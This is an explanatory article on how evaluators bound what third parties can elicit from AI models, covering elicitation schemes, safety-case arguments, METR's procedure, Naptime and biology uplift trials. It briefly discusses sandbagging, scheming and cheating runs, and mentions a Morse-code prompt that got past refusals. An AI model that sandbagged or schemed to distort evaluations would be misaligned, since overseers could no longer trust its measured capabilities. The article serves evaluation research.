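# Bounding what third parties can elicit from an AI model in capability evaluations

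## Why a capability score is only a lower bound

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run them mainly in areas where a capable model could help someone do serious damage, such as biological weapons and computer intrusion. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind describes the aim as finding out whether a system is approaching, or has passed, a level of capability that would make severe harm possible.

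Some of these tests are human uplift trials, in which people attempt a hard or dangerous task with a model's help and the testers measure how far they get. In others, the model works through a set of tasks and a program scores the results. Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas her team thinks of an evaluation as something closer to a protocol. The testers work on practice tasks until they have fixed the failures unrelated to the model's ability, then run the model on a separate set of test tasks and watch for signs that something has gone wrong.

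Developers use evaluation results to help decide whether to release a model. Before they offer it to the public or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone who has them can run and alter), they need to estimate the most that other people could get it to do. The evaluation measures only the most that the evaluators got it to do.

### One model, many scores

A language model's performance on a task depends heavily on how the evaluator sets it up. Elicitation is any effort to raise a finished model's performance on a task. An evaluator can reword the prompt, add worked examples, supply tools, or place the model inside a scaffold, a program that lets it use those tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The evaluator can also allow more computation per task, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. A specific combination of prompt,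 tools, scaffold, amount of computation and training is an elicitation scheme. Every score depends on the scheme as well as the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends treating the model and the procedure for eliciting it as one system, even in the simplest uses.

METR (2024) studied how scores change after a model's main training by running versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, server repair and research questions. With a simple scaffold, the raw model had a success rate of 5%. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, reached 30% with the same scaffold. METR's researchers then built a scaffold with more tools and a second model that picked the most promising of eight proposed actions at every step. With it, the model reached 38%, an increase that could be due to chance. Two publicly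 available agent programs running the same model did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold, so a more elaborate scaffold is not always better. The raw model's 5% is probably too low, because the researchers spent only a day or two on prompting it.

Models newer than GPT-4 still show this spread in scores. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on 89 command-line tasks in which a single model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it ran in. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on what models can do, argues that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about one testing configuration unless it includes an account of how the capability was elicited.

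### The notation, and an invented example

Write s(M, e) for the score of model M under elicitation scheme e. A third party T is anyone other than the evaluator who may use, modify or obtain the model, and E(T) is the set of schemes within T's reach, given T's access, skill, money and time. T's true reach is the highest score in that set:

reach(T) = max s(M, e) over all e in E(T)

The evaluator does not observe this number. The evaluator tries a finite set of schemes, S, and observes the best of those:

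best(S) = max s(M, e) over all e in S

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the score better elicitation would reach. For a third party T, the gap is reach(T) − best(S).

Fine-tuning counts as part of e here, so M always means the model as the developer left it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) treats the line between M and e as a choice that each study has to make. If the study tests the bare model, a prompt or scaffold is an input, while fine-tuning produces a different model. If it tests the whole deployed system, a change to any part produces a different system. Either convention works as long as the evaluator applies it consistently.

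Now suppose that four schemes exist for some set of tasks, with the scores below.

| Scheme | Score | Chat user | API user | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1: a plain question in a chat window | 20% | can use | can use | can use |
| e2: detailed instructions and a tool for running code | 45% | cannot | can use | can use |
| e3: as e2, with eight attempts and a program that picks the best | 60% | cannot | can use | can use |
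| e4: as e3, after fine-tuning on similar tasks | 80% | cannot | cannot | can use |
| True reach | | 20% | 60% | 80% |

(An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, which is how people attach scaffolds to models they do not possess.)

An evaluator who tries e1 and e2 reports 45%. This score is a lower bound both for the API user, with a gap of 15 points, and for someone who holds the weights, with a gap of 35 points. The evaluator cannot calculate either gap without the scores of e3 and e4.

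The evaluator scored 45% with a tool the chat user does not have, so 45% is not a lower bound for the chat user, whose true reach is 20%. A measured score is a lower bound on T's reach only if T can use the scheme that produced it. Therefore, reach(T) is at least the best score among the schemes in both S and E(T).

This matters most when evaluators use stronger methods than the third parties they worry about. Suppose a second evaluator tries e1 and e4 and reports 80%. This establishes only that the API user can reach at least 20%. The API user's true reach is 60%, so 80% is in fact above it, but no one could tell that from these results without running e3. Treating 80% as a ceiling also requires the dominance condition: for every scheme the third party could use, the evaluator tried one that scores at least as well, within a stated margin.

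The means need not be technical. *Foundational Challenges* gives the example of a model that can add and learns to multiply from a prompt that spells out the whole procedure as additions. It leaves open whether such a prompt reveals an ability or installs one. This mostly doesn't matter for bounding third parties, since T can get the ability with a prompt either way. But it matters who could have written the prompt. If a virologist on the evaluation team writes the plan of an experiment into the instructions, the score reflects the virologist's expertise as well as the model's ability, and a third party without that training cannot count on matching it.

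Noise is a smaller complication. METR's figures of 30% and 38% were each uncertain by about six points either way. An evaluator who tries many schemes and reports the highest score will tend to pick one that was partly lucky, so the reported score will be somewhat higher than the scheme's real average. Rerunning the winning scheme on fresh tasks corrects for this.

### Why successes and failures do not weigh the same

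An evaluator can show that T can reach 60% by finding a single scheme in E(T) that scores 60%, but showing that T cannot reach it requires showing that every scheme in E(T) falls short, and E(T) includes every prompt T could type. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task establishes a lower bound on a system's capability, while failing shows little, because no principled method exists for telling whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. Their example is a test of finding and exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the flaws in the set. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

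Evaluators need to check successes too. A model may have memorised a published solution or guessed well, and METR (2024) tells evaluators to look for both in its guidelines on elicitation. A score on test tasks may also fail to carry over to the real activity they imitate. An evaluator can check a particular success for these problems, but can't check a failure in a comparable way, because the elicitation scheme that would have worked may be one that nobody has thought of.

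Failed attempts to elicit a capability are some evidence that the model lacks it. If an evaluator draws 300 prompts at random from those that users might write, and none works, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in a hundred such prompts would work. That would be reassuring if users also drew prompts at random, but someone who wants the result will search for a prompt that works, and can then reuse it and share it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after release. It concludes more generally that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. *The Elicitation Game*, an experimental study of elicitation, likewise notes numerous cases in which people elicited previously hidden capabilities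 from models, sometimes long after release.

Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, but that they could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding what it can do. These claims are consistent because an upper bound on misuse by T has to cover only E(T), whereas an upper bound on the model itself would have to cover every possible scheme, including schemes no human will ever find. E(T) is still enormous, but it has limits, and an evaluator may be able to argue about them. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators had this advantage over attackers at the time of their writing.

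### Third parties, sorted by access

Much of what separates one third party from another is the access each has to the model.

A chat user can vary the wording and little else. An API user can also add tools and scaffolds and pay for many attempts. Both work through the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off, and both face the model's refusals. METR's guidelines classify ethical refusals as spurious failures, meaning failures that do not reflect a real limit on ability, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. But a refusal does limit what people who cannot fine-tune get from the model, unless they find a wording that avoids it. So a score from a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, is not automatically a lower bound for a chat user.

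Some developers also sell a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further without holding its weights, but only in the ways the service supports. In METR's study of GPT-4, OpenAI's service allowed only training on example answers and probably adjusted only part of the model. METR thought that full access to the weights might give substantially stronger results.

Anyone who downloads open weights can train the model on their own machines in any way they can afford. Riegler and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such weights or monitor their use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore recommends that testers be able to fine-tune a model before its release, especially if its developers plan to publish the weights.

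Someone who steals closed weights has much the same technical options as someone who holds open ones. Thieves are a far smaller group, but they may include states. Barnett and Thiergart stress that theft removes any advantage evaluators had from private access to the weights or to an unrestricted version of the model. They also doubt that evaluators can match a state's specialists, or even judge how good those specialists are, because the relevant information is secret. METR adds a company's own employees to the people who might modify a model.

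E(T) depends on resources as well as access. A well-funded API user may get further than a hobbyist with a downloaded model and one graphics card. If T is a large group, E(T) is what its most successful member can elicit, so an average over users or attempts is the wrong quantity. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) similarly argues that describing the frontier requires best-case performance, meaning what an agent can accomplish with enough resources to get around incidental obstacles, whereas measuring average performance requires large samples. It allows human testers to step in when an agent meets a policy refusal or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors), much as a determined user would.

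### What people can extract, and what a model might do unprompted

Josh Clymer, in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on how dangerous a model's performance could become if a human adversary modified it or worked with it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on how dangerously a model might perform because inputs it meets after deployment unlock behaviour that testing did not. The techniques overlap, and a single evaluation may involve both. A team of testers does the human-bounding part by standing in for a user who tries to scaffold the model for a dangerous task. The developer then covers generalization by building a model that behaves as badly as an untrusted model plausibly might.

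Clymer defines a capability evaluation as something that yields an upper bound. This can mislead, because he means the whole procedure, in which the evaluator chooses a measure of risk, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy and extrapolates from there. The raw score, best(S), comes from the third step and is not an upper bound by itself.

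In the human-bounding problem, which is to bound what third parties can elicit from a model, the model's own conduct matters when it distorts the measurement. It does so above all through sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. If sandbagging lowers every score in S, and a user later finds a prompt that restores full performance, the evaluator will have underestimated what that user could elicit, however many schemes the team tried. Mahran proves that, under idealised conditions, no evaluator who sees only behaviour can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. A safety argument that infers the absence of an ability from behaviour alone therefore has to assume that the model was not sandbagging.

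## How an evaluation can support an upper bound

To claim that a third party T cannot get a dangerous result out of a model M, an evaluator has to build an argument around the test score. The argument usually has five premises:

- The evaluator has named the third parties who matter, with their access, skill, money and time.
- The evaluation team is at least as strong at elicitation as they are.
- The team's best score on the test tasks was best(S).
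- A stated margin covers anything better that the third parties could find.
- Anyone able to cause the real harm with the model's help could also score above a certain threshold on the test tasks.

If the premises hold and best(S) plus the margin falls below the threshold, T cannot cause the harm with M.

Companies in fields such as nuclear power and aviation write up this kind of reasoning as a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024), which adapts the practice to AI, uses the term inability argument for the claim that a system is too weak to be dangerous even if the developer published its weights and removed every restriction. A control argument is the weaker claim that the system cannot cause the harm while the developer's monitoring and other restrictions stay in place. A bound on what an API user can elicit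 falls between the two, because it depends on the developer keeping the weights secure. *Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as potentially strong but predicts that developers will lose the ability to make them as models improve, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

### The dominance condition

The premises about the team's strength and the margin come together in the dominance condition. Write d for the margin, in the same units as the score. The condition is:

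for every e in E(T), there is some e′ in S such that s(M, e) ≤ s(M, e′) + d

No scheme in S scores above best(S), so no scheme in E(T) can score above best(S) + d. This gives the upper bound:

reach(T) ≤ best(S) + d

The evaluator can use schemes that T cannot. In the invented example above, the fine-tuned scheme e4 scored 80% and was unavailable to the API user. An evaluator who tried e4 did at least as well as the API user can, so d = 0 and 80% is a valid ceiling for that user, though it is 20 points too high. An evaluator who tried only e1 and e2 has a best score of 45% and needs a margin of at least 15 points to cover e3, which scores 60%. If that evaluator adds only 10 points and announces a ceiling of 55%, the ceiling is wrong, and the evaluator cannot detect the mistake from their own results.

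The condition is mathematically equivalent to the bound. If T's reach is at most best(S) + d, then the evaluator's best scheme matches every scheme in E(T) to within d. So the condition does not make the bound any easier to prove, and nobody can check it by running every scheme. But it lets an evaluator argue about a whole class of schemes at once. For example, an evaluator might claim that a helpful-only model does at least as well on a task as the ordinary model does under any jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get past refusals. This claim covers an enormous number of prompts, and a single jailbreak that outscored the helpful-only model by more than d would disprove it.

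Evaluators have to estimate the margin from something other than the test scores. *Safety Cases* suggests testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and on its component steps, to see how far it is from succeeding. A model that fails a much simplified cyberattack seems further from carrying out a real one than a model that fails only at the last step. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that a better elicitation method could raise performance on both the easy and the dangerous tasks. In the buffer overflow tests described earlier, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, so any margin smaller than 66 points would have been too small.

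### A team that stands in for attackers

In practice, evaluators mostly compare people rather than schemes. In the method Josh Clymer's essay for Redwood Research describes, the developer replaces the untrusted human with a bounding adversary, a team at least as dangerous as that person, and measures what the team can do. Clymer thinks that as long as the model and its surroundings stay fixed, judging the substitution only requires comparing the team's labour and skill with the person's.

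His example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably outnumbers all the likely lone attackers combined, and each member is probably more skilled. The team is not more competent than the whole community working on open models, but when that community publishes a better scaffold or fine-tuning method, the contractors can read about it as easily as the terrorists can, so they keep their lead.

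The same reasoning does not cover every possible user of an open-weights model. Clymer doubts that any developer could assemble a bounding adversary for the whole machine-learning research community, because researchers will keep inventing methods after the evaluation ends, and these could make a published model much more dangerous. He suggests forecasting the improvements or rerunning the evaluation as methods advance, though rerunning it helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

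Clymer's comparison is plausible for lone attackers, but rough. A stronger team will usually find better schemes than a weaker one, but it can miss something that a weaker searcher finds by luck or through unusual expertise. Skill in elicitation is also different from knowledge of the harm, so a hundred good prompt writers with no training in virology might do worse than one disaffected virologist.

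Evaluators can also have better access than the people they imitate. They can use helpful-only models, fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, and get advice from the developer about which techniques work. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version described as "railfree", access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold (METR, 2026). An ordinary customer has few of these advantages, but someone who steals the weights gains the most important ones. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited expert opinion that determined states could already steal model weights.

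A state that could steal a model may not want to. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that sophisticated attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend heavily on eliciting capabilities from a model that is no better than their own staff. This gives some protection, but less once a model has abilities the state lacks or makes an attack cheap enough to automate on a large scale.

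How hard the team must work at elicitation therefore depends on which attacker it is standing in for. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) accept limited elicitation where the attacker is unsophisticated. For the most capable attackers, they ask for state-of-the-art elicitation, including tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. The team would keep refining these on practice tasks until it saw no more spurious failures and further effort brought little improvement. They also want the team to watch public leaderboards for techniques it has missed.

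Even then they see two gaps. People who discover better techniques may keep them secret, and a state may have private training data, such as its own database of software vulnerabilities, that gives better results than anything the evaluators can assemble. Goemans and colleagues would compensate by setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that an unexpected improvement does not immediately make the model dangerous. This has the same effect as enlarging d, and it does not settle how large an improvement to allow for.

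### When users outnumber testers

A common objection is that a few dozen testers with a few weeks cannot search as widely as millions of users can after release. The testers' greater skill does not by itself answer this objection. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of finding a scheme that would make a model succeed at a dangerous task, while each user has only a 1% chance. If 1,000 users search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is above 99.99%, which is higher than the team's chance.

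Better access can make it unnecessary for evaluators to search for the best prompt. If a model knows how to do something but refuses, users have to find a wording that gets past the refusal, but a team with a helpful-only model can simply ask. If the helpful-only model does at least as well as the ordinary model does under any wording, the number of wordings users try doesn't matter. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) accordingly says that evaluators may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation for misuse if they have such access while the public has only a monitored API.

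This reply is strong for refusals and weaker for everything else. Access to a helpful-only model does not help testers think of a clever scaffold, and API users can build scaffolds too. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability without anyone finding the right prompt, but the usual method requires good examples of the task. If the weights are published, outsiders have the same access as the testers and outnumber them.

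### Strict and probabilistic bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot put an upper bound on a model's capabilities, and that more thorough testing would not solve the problem as long as evaluators infer capability from observed behaviour. One reason is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may look safe, yet might learn what it lacks if given the right documents. Another reason is that evaluators test only for the dangers they have thought of.

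Even bounding human misuse, which they allow is possible in principle, would require evaluators to find every route to harm that attackers could find. In 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations missed important routes or under-elicited the models.

Others reply that a strict guarantee is more than a release decision needs. A developer could instead estimate a range for what a given attacker might achieve with a given budget, and restrict the model if the top of that range crosses a danger threshold. In the notation used here, the claim becomes:

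the probability that reach(T) ≤ best(S) + d is at least 1 − ε

where ε is the chance of error the developer will accept. *Safety Cases* recommends a smaller tolerance for worse outcomes, on the model of aviation, where a risk matrix sets the likelihood of an event against its severity.

The evaluator now has to justify a probability. The natural evidence would be a record of earlier elicitation gaps: how often later users beat the evaluators' best score, and by how much. If later scores had stayed within 20 points of the evaluators' in 95 of 100 comparable cases, a margin of 20 points would have some support. The evaluator would still be assuming that the next model and the next attacker resemble the earlier ones.

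METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max provides an example of a probabilistic upper bound, although it covers risks from OpenAI developing its models further, not misuse. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected OpenAI's past rate of improvement about six months ahead, and the 97.5th percentile of the projection was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour time horizon was too short for the dangers it was considering.

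METR also tested how much too low its measurement might be. Counting cheating runs as successes raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks instead raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. OpenAI's own scaffold did worse than METR's. None of these changes came close to changing the conclusion, which is good evidence that the upper bound does not depend on one debatable choice.

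However, the percentile covers only the uncertainty within METR's statistical model. METR says that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI without independently verifying them, including that OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique it knew would drastically improve performance. The strength of the ceiling therefore depends partly on OpenAI's knowledge and candour.

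Quantifying a whole safety case is even harder. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold for their template because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a quantitative one reliably. But they suggest that developers assign a probability to each claim and carry it through the argument. For example, if the five premises at the start of this section are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

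A figure is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. One claim in the case includes a figure of less than 1 in 40,000, with a note that the figure needs more justification and that any future version of the case would probably drop the part based on inability.

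Both sides accept that testing cannot prove a strict ceiling on a model, and that a ceiling on human misuse is possible in principle. They disagree about whether evaluators can estimate the chance of error well enough to act on it. A strong team with a helpful-only model probably can, at least roughly, when the potential misuser is an amateur with chat access. It is hard to see what evidence could support such an estimate for a state with stolen weights.

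### From test tasks to real harm

Evaluators cannot test a model by having it help make a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer and meant to require the same abilities. A bound on the proxy score supports a conclusion about the harm only if the proxy is necessary for it, meaning that nobody who fails the proxy could cause the harm some other way. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list this as one of three assumptions behind any evaluation of an existing model. The other two are that the evaluators have considered all the relevant threats and that they have elicited the model adequately. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and outside experts to review the justifications.

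Goemans and colleagues show how a developer might fill in this step for cyberattacks. In their scenario, a technically minded person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxies are capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The evaluators measure how well such people and cybersecurity apprentices do on the exercises without the model. The argument succeeds if non-experts with the model still do worse than apprentices without it.

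One proposal is to test the easiest harmful scenarios first, because a model too weak for these is unlikely to enable harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the order of difficulty among attacks is fairly stable. The proposal treats unfamiliar kinds of attack separately. Evaluators cannot list these in advance, so it relies on monitoring after release to catch them, which may be too late for a model with open weights.

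A developer under commercial pressure may pick proxy tasks that its model does badly on. Scores on separate tasks may also understate what the model can do when it combines its skills. Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders review the tasks and using experiments with people to set the thresholds, but they concede that volunteers may lack a real attacker's motives and constraints.

Published inability arguments are often sketches for this reason. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines one for a widely used system, based on capability limits the system must not cross, but explicitly does not claim that such a case would be sound. Google DeepMind went further and published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that includes evaluations. That case concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, so it does not bound what people can elicit, but it relies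 on the same inference from test tasks to harm.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found when they examined the case over three months. They praised its explicit structure and the release of the evaluations, but disputed the premise that a model could cause severe harm only if it could conceal its actions as well as the most skilled humans. They cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, one change to a privileged system was enough to cause the damage, and nobody had to hide anything. A low score on a stealth test therefore cannot rule out severe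 harm if such harm does not require stealth.

The reviewers also could not tell whether "the AI model" in Google DeepMind's claim meant the language model alone or the model with its scaffold, tools and memory. This would be a serious omission in a bound on what third parties can elicit, because it leaves unclear which elicitation schemes the bound covers.

### A valid ceiling can be far too high

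Inferring real harm from a proxy can also overestimate it. A model may do very well on the proxy while people who use it for the real activity gain little. The upper bound still holds in that case, but it is so far above the actual harm that a developer might restrict the model for no benefit.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of this, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models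 ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous conversations. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use the models. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

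This effect is much smaller than written biology tests might suggest, since models of the time were outperforming experts on them. But the trial does not show that the effect was zero. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With so few actual successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

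Part of the gap came from the users. Participants got good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to get correct genetic sequences and reagents for another task. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A second experiment helps separate the difficulty of using a model from the difficulty of laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. With models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. They beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did even better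 without the novices, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models. They still gained far more than the people in the laboratory did.

Together, the two studies suggest that a benchmark score overstated what a novice could do in a laboratory with a mid-2025 model, because novices elicit less from a model than evaluators do and because laboratory work takes more than correct answers. The studies provide much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

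The trial also cannot serve as an upper bound on its own. It measured how a group of novices did on average, but the person who matters may be the most capable user. The models it used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, or what people could do with scaffolds and laboratory tools built around a model.

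## Eliciting with prompts, tools and scaffolds

Most people who use a closed model cannot change its weights, but they can change its prompts, tools and scaffolds. An evaluation team has to match theirs to bound what these users can elicit.

### Project Naptime

The buffer overflow tests described earlier, from Meta's 2024 benchmark CyberSecEval 2, show how much elicitation can matter. None of the models Meta tested did well, and its researchers concluded that language models were not yet likely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

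Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. The model received a program's entire source file and had to reply with one string of input that would break the program. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an input that almost worked.

Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, which gave the model roughly the tools a human researcher would have: one for looking up parts of the code, a Python interpreter for working out exact inputs, and a debugger for watching the program run. When the model reported success, the scaffold checked the claim automatically. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. They ran many separate attempts because models were bad at exploring several ideas within a single attempt.

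| Average score on the buffer overflow tests | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's own run and reached 1.00 in ten attempts with Naptime. These scores, like the 5% and 71% given earlier, are averages that include partial credit, not shares of the flaws exploited. When Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt, every solution earned only partial credit, even over 20 attempts, so none was a complete exploit.

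Extra attempts alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20, so most of its improvement came from the scaffold. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the same scaffold. Glazunov and Brand noticed that smaller models had trouble chaining the tools together, and that Meta never mentioned in its prompt that the task was to exploit a flaw. When they added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72, a gain that an evaluator with an excellent scaffold could have missed by leaving that sentence out.

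Repeated attempts help in this case because software can check each one. An attacker could discard nineteen failures and keep the one success. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory usually has no such check, so a best-of-twenty score would overstate what that person could get from the model.

Some of the improvement on a second set of tests did not come from elicitation. In these tests, the model had to crash a program through a more complicated memory error. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts, but a more reliable crash detector had already doubled it to 0.32 on a single attempt with Meta's original prompt. Glazunov and Brand also found that many of the programs had an easy, unintended crash. After they removed it, the 0.76 score fell to 0.55.

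These figures soon went out of date and are a poor guide to what current models can do. In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could matter to working security researchers. That October, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the developers fixed it the day they received the report, according to Google Project Zero (2024).

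### METR's elicitation procedure

An evaluator can't be sure of thinking of the right scaffold. In guidelines from March 2024, METR proposed a way to estimate what further elicitation would achieve without doing all of it. Evaluators make a moderate effort at elicitation, read through the remaining failures, and judge which ones would be easy to fix with more work.

The evaluators begin with basic elicitation. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and handle tasks that exceed its context window. METR also expects some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluators use the one that scores highest.

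The tasks are in two groups, a development set and a test set. The evaluators run the model on the development set, read what it did, and sort its failures into three types:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, describe how to do the task without doing it, or never see the full instructions because a bug cut them short.
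- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea or lose track of its goal.
- A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may cause trouble elsewhere. For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it uses up its computing allowance. Telling it to hurry would help here and lead to mistakes on other tasks.

METR lists three properties that a model's failure should have to count as spurious. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, evaluators could train GPT-4 to identify examples of it with high accuracy, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. A line in the prompt may fix a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but a model that sometimes guesses too easy and sometimes too hard probably lacks the ability to judge difficulty.

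The evaluators fix what they can and run the development tasks again. They stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new causes keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important ones.

The evaluators then run the test set. If a failure there is spurious, they can fix it and rerun the task, correct it by hand and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures in the results. They may treat trade-offs as spurious, or count them as real failures after a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development set.

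The next step is to check for red flags. The success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones suggest lucky guesses. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated runs of one ten-point task would also be suspicious. If the total score drops a lot when the evaluators exclude or redo some runs, METR takes that as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

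Finally, the evaluators sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they added to the measured score is sufficient. METR does not ask them to rule out that another team could find a much better strategy by trying 100 of them within a week.

This declaration is much weaker than the dominance condition. Users of a popular model will try far more than a hundred strategies. But METR also recommends checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to beat the score. If evaluators did this regularly, they would build the record of past elicitation gaps that a probabilistic bound needs.

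### Twenty runs, four scores

Suppose a test set has 20 tasks and the model attempts each once. It succeeds on 8 and fails on 12. The evaluators read the 12 failures and classify five as spurious: two refusals, two runs in which the model stopped to wait for approval, and one in which a bug cut off the instructions. They classify two more as trade-offs and the remaining five as real.

| What the evaluators do | Successes | Score |
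|---|---|---|
| Let every failure stand | 8 | 40% |
| Fix and rerun the spurious failures, three of which then succeed | 11 | 55% |
| Count all spurious failures as successes | 13 | 65% |
| Count the trade-offs as successes too | 15 | 75% |

The evaluators saw the model reach 40%. If they report 65%, they include five successes that nobody saw, so that figure is not strictly a lower bound. They worked out the extra 25 points from the transcripts. The 65% isn't an upper bound either, since a future scaffold might turn some of the five real failures into successes.

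Counting a refusal as a success assumes that the model would have finished the task if it had not refused. A run that ended at the first step is poor evidence of whether the model could complete the later ones. Rerunning the task takes more work but avoids this assumption, and here it gives a score 10 points lower.

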